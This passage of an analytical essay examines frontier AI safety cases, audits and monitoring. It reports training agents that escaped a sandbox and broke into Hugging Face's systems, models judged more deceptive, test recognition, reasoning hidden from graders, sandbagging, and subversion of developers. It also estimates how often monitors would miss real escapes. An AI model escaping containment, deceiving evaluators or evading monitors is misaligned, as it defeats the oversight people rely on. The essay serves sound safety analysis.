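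Secrecy adds to the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. Another company training a more persistent agent therefore can't check whether its own model does worse on the same ones.

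OpenAI has also tried to learn about large training runs from small ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Bad behaviour in a small run is a good reason to stop, but good behaviour is a much weaker reason to go ahead unless somebody knows how the behaviour changes with scale. Researchers have a formula for how over-optimisation of proxy rewards changes with scale, but not for how well models stay within authorised limits.

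### Arguing case by case

OpenAI published its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved the model. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case like those nuclear operators make, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star".

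The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, so that training does not reward hacking, and should penalise models that try to exploit their environment. They should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that is graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its plans.
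- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) using partly trained versions of the frontier model. They should do the same to every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

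The guidelines cover training but not deployment, either inside the company or outside it.

These are sensible precautions, but a safety case also has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose containment stops 99% of escape attempts and monitoring catches 99% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model skilled enough to get out of a sandbox may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitor catches only half of the real escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds unnoticed. Developers can measure how well a monitor detects staged escapes, but they need a reason to think real ones would look similar.

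Developers would need to argue case by case that their AI systems are safe even if the field had general laws. Nuclear engineers have plenty of physical laws to work from and still write a separate safety case for each plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, which would be reasonable however good the theory was.

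If AI safety had general laws, developers could rely on them for part of a safety argument. An engineer showing that a pipe will hold can cite accepted figures for the strength of steel. To show that a model will not conceal its reasoning, an AI developer needs evidence about that particular model and must also defend the method that produced it. There is still little agreement on how to do this, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

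OpenAI attributes the difficulty to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If that is right, evidence from one level may not carry over to the next, which is the problem of extrapolation. Poor measurement also contributes. Even if capability stopped rising, developers would struggle to make a convincing case from tests that models can distinguish from ordinary use.

The argument probably gets harder as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage. During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and it now favours training frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important as models gain broader access.

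An engineer doesn't need a theory of how models generalise to check whether a group of computers is cut off from the internet. But a released agent often needs internet access to be useful. The case for releasing it therefore depends more on how the model will behave, which is much harder to establish.

### Recognising good research

Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, argued in 2023 that modern AI engineers build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data without learning much about how minds work. He saw three obstacles to aligning systems smarter than people:

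1. Research that helps people direct AI will probably also make it more capable, and a science of AI would probably increase its power long before it solved alignment.
2. Without a mature science, it is prohibitively difficult to build an institution that reliably tells real solutions from false ones.
3. Some parts of a system's design will depend on a theory of cognition that has to work on the first attempt at high stakes.

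Only the second clearly results from having no general laws. The first could get worse if researchers discovered such laws, because companies could use them to build stronger models. The third would matter much less if people could undo a failed attempt and try again.

One reply to Soares is that finding a training method that gives a network the right general properties does not require understanding the network well enough to rewrite it by hand. Another is that AI was hardly more scientific when it had no working systems to study, because researchers then judged theories largely by the status of whoever proposed them. Both replies have some force, but Soares's second obstacle is knowing whether a method has worked, which is a separate problem from finding one.

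People have sometimes recognised a real solution without a mature science. During the Boston smallpox epidemic of 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people with material from smallpox sores. About 2% of them died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease in the ordinary way. The comparison was imperfect because he did not choose his patients at random, but people could judge the treatment by counting deaths long before anyone identified the virus. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for research whose success people cannot measure, or can measure only when it is too late.

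The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in 2025. He thinks that much of what he calls empirical alignment research looks like normal science, and that people have a fairly good record of judging normal science. Conceptual alignment research is harder to judge because people mostly have to check it by thinking about it. For example, an experiment on whether a training method reduces sycophancy is empirical, while an argument about what a system far more capable than today's would do with its first chance to escape is largely conceptual.

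Carlsmith makes the distinction because he wants AI to do much of the alignment research, safely and at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building a system that can do this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build this system. But developers who can't judge the research may train the system to produce work that only looks good.

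Reviewers can judge research by the work itself or by how it was produced. With human colleagues they usually do both, and they can often trust that those colleagues are trying to get the right answer. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. If half of the arguments they receive are sound, three-quarters of those they accept will be sound. Now suppose the arguments come from an AI system that has learned to write what reviewers like, and only one in ten is sound. Three-quarters of the arguments they accept will then be unsound, even though they accept sound and unsound arguments at the same rates as before.

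Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve how people check other research. The agents that reduced ten known alignment failures are early evidence that the first step can work where benchmarks exist. Automated researchers could then, for example, plant subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments and measure how often reviewers find them with AI assistance. This seems a good plan, but success would show only that reviewers can find the kinds of mistakes someone knew how to plant. A system with its own goals might also sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

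Some of the barriers are unrelated to general laws. Carlsmith worries that a young field has few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and that developers might not leave enough time for the research even if they had a system that could do it. He is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems can also slow the automation of capabilities research, though mistakes there may do less harm.

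Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is more doubtful about the plan. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicts that companies will already be using AI widely in risky settings by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also expects safety to come from many layers of work rather than one brilliant idea that an AI could discover. Even after researchers accept a result, adoption can be slow. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, an algorithm for checking whether data have changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020.

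### What an auditor can check

There is no agreed way to calculate an AI system's risk from its test scores. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's profit because accountants broadly agree on how to calculate it from the company's records.

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI. The framework mainly covers models released outside the company, but OpenAI also applies it to some internal uses, where the risk is that a model will get round oversight.

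Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of help with dangerous biology, and its new model scores 18%. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test properly, used the version it plans to release, reported the right number and kept its promise. But to know whether 20% is a safe limit, the auditor would need to know how the score relates to the chance that somebody causes an epidemic. Without an accepted theory or a long record of accidents, experts have to set the limit mostly by judgement.

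The EU's code also relies on extrapolation when it lets a developer do without outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on suitable capability tests and have no known differences that would be expected to increase the risk. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a model's willingness to exceed its instructions could change without affecting those scores.

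Outside assessors can sometimes look more closely. OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Each claim involves something the assessors can examine and something they would have to assume.

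| Claim | Evidence they could examine | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | What the rewards favoured | Habits that training rewarded will not turn into subversion in new settings |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of the tests | The model would behave the same way if it were sure nobody was testing it |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Records and alerts | The monitors would have noticed |
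| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Detection of staged examples | Real examples would resemble the staged ones |

More access would improve the evidence, but only better theory or a much longer record of experience could remove the assumptions.

Secrecy also limits the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when such a restriction has affected its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

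Navaie suggests a more modest aim for audits, which is to make safety claims open to inspection and challenge without certifying that a system is safe. His proposed code of research practice would also require stronger evidence for claims when being wrong would have more severe or less reversible consequences. Auditors could do much of this now. But the public, or a company's own managers, may read "the developer followed its procedures" as "the model is safe".

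A later OpenAI proposal has the same gap. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate perplexity roughly before they train a model. They have no comparable law for how much protection a model at that level needs, and the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

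### Reducing harm without laws

Barak doesn't think safety has to wait for a deeper understanding of AI. He argues that people already control corporations and complex software without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. For the most dangerous uses, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. A user has to get past a model's refusal only once to get a forbidden answer, but has to evade the monitor on every request to avoid detection. If a monitor detects 20% of dangerous requests and a plan requires 30 of them, the chance that it misses all 30 is 0.8^30, or about one in 800, assuming its misses are independent. Somebody also has to act on its alerts in time.

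A test OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. The company replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the recorded break-in to Hugging Face's systems.

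The monitoring was soon tested in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured network service. The system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But according to Mint, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, Help Net Security had reported that OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The delay was therefore a failure to act quickly on a warning, which a company can fix without a theory of AI. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

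Local repairs can prevent bad behaviour as well as catch it. OpenAI describes building tests from real incidents with long-running agents. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. One cause of the bad behaviour was that models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with new safeguards, it caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and judged all those it missed to be of low severity.

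This is good engineering, and none of it required a general law. But replays may overstate how well a monitor works, because its designers already know what went wrong and the recorded agent can't change its behaviour to avoid detection. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it.

Aviation shows how much people can achieve by learning from accidents, although they also had a great deal of physics to help them. Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident per 16 million modern commercial flights. But deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, halving about every seven and a half years. He accepts that AI developers do not have 50 years, and that they have no single outcome to track, such as whether a plane landed safely.

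Learning from incidents is weakest when nobody can repeat or reverse the failure. As Navaie argues, researchers can't ethically test a system until it fails if the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. Developers give such harms special attention. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk, one of which is that it should be "instantaneous or irremediable". Another is that it should be measurable, so the framework placed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the areas that needed more research before the company could track them fully. But a model that can sandbag may also make measurements of every other risk unreliable.

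Suppose a type of AI system has 20 unknown flaws, and each has a 5% chance of causing an incident in any year. Engineers repair each flaw after it causes an incident. If all the incidents are recoverable, the system gradually becomes safer. But if one flaw would cause an irreversible disaster, the chance that it does so within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Repairing the other 19 flaws doesn't reduce that chance unless some of those repairs also happen to fix this one.

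Lessons from small failures might well prevent a final one. The Hugging Face attack was recoverable, and OpenAI concluded from it that sandboxes alone should not be trusted to contain very capable models. That lesson should apply to worse escapes too. But anyone who expects such lessons to prevent a final failure is making a general claim about how AI systems fail. If the claim is wrong, they may find out only from the disaster, and Soares's third obstacle is about this problem.

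Developers can rely less on predicting how AI systems will behave by keeping them out of situations where one mistake would be final. Training a model without internet access does this to some extent, as would requiring human approval before an agent can control a power grid. These limits work even if nobody knows how the model thinks, as long as the model cannot get around them. However, people want capable agents largely because such agents can act with less supervision, and each restriction a company removes makes the company rely more on predicting what the agent will do.
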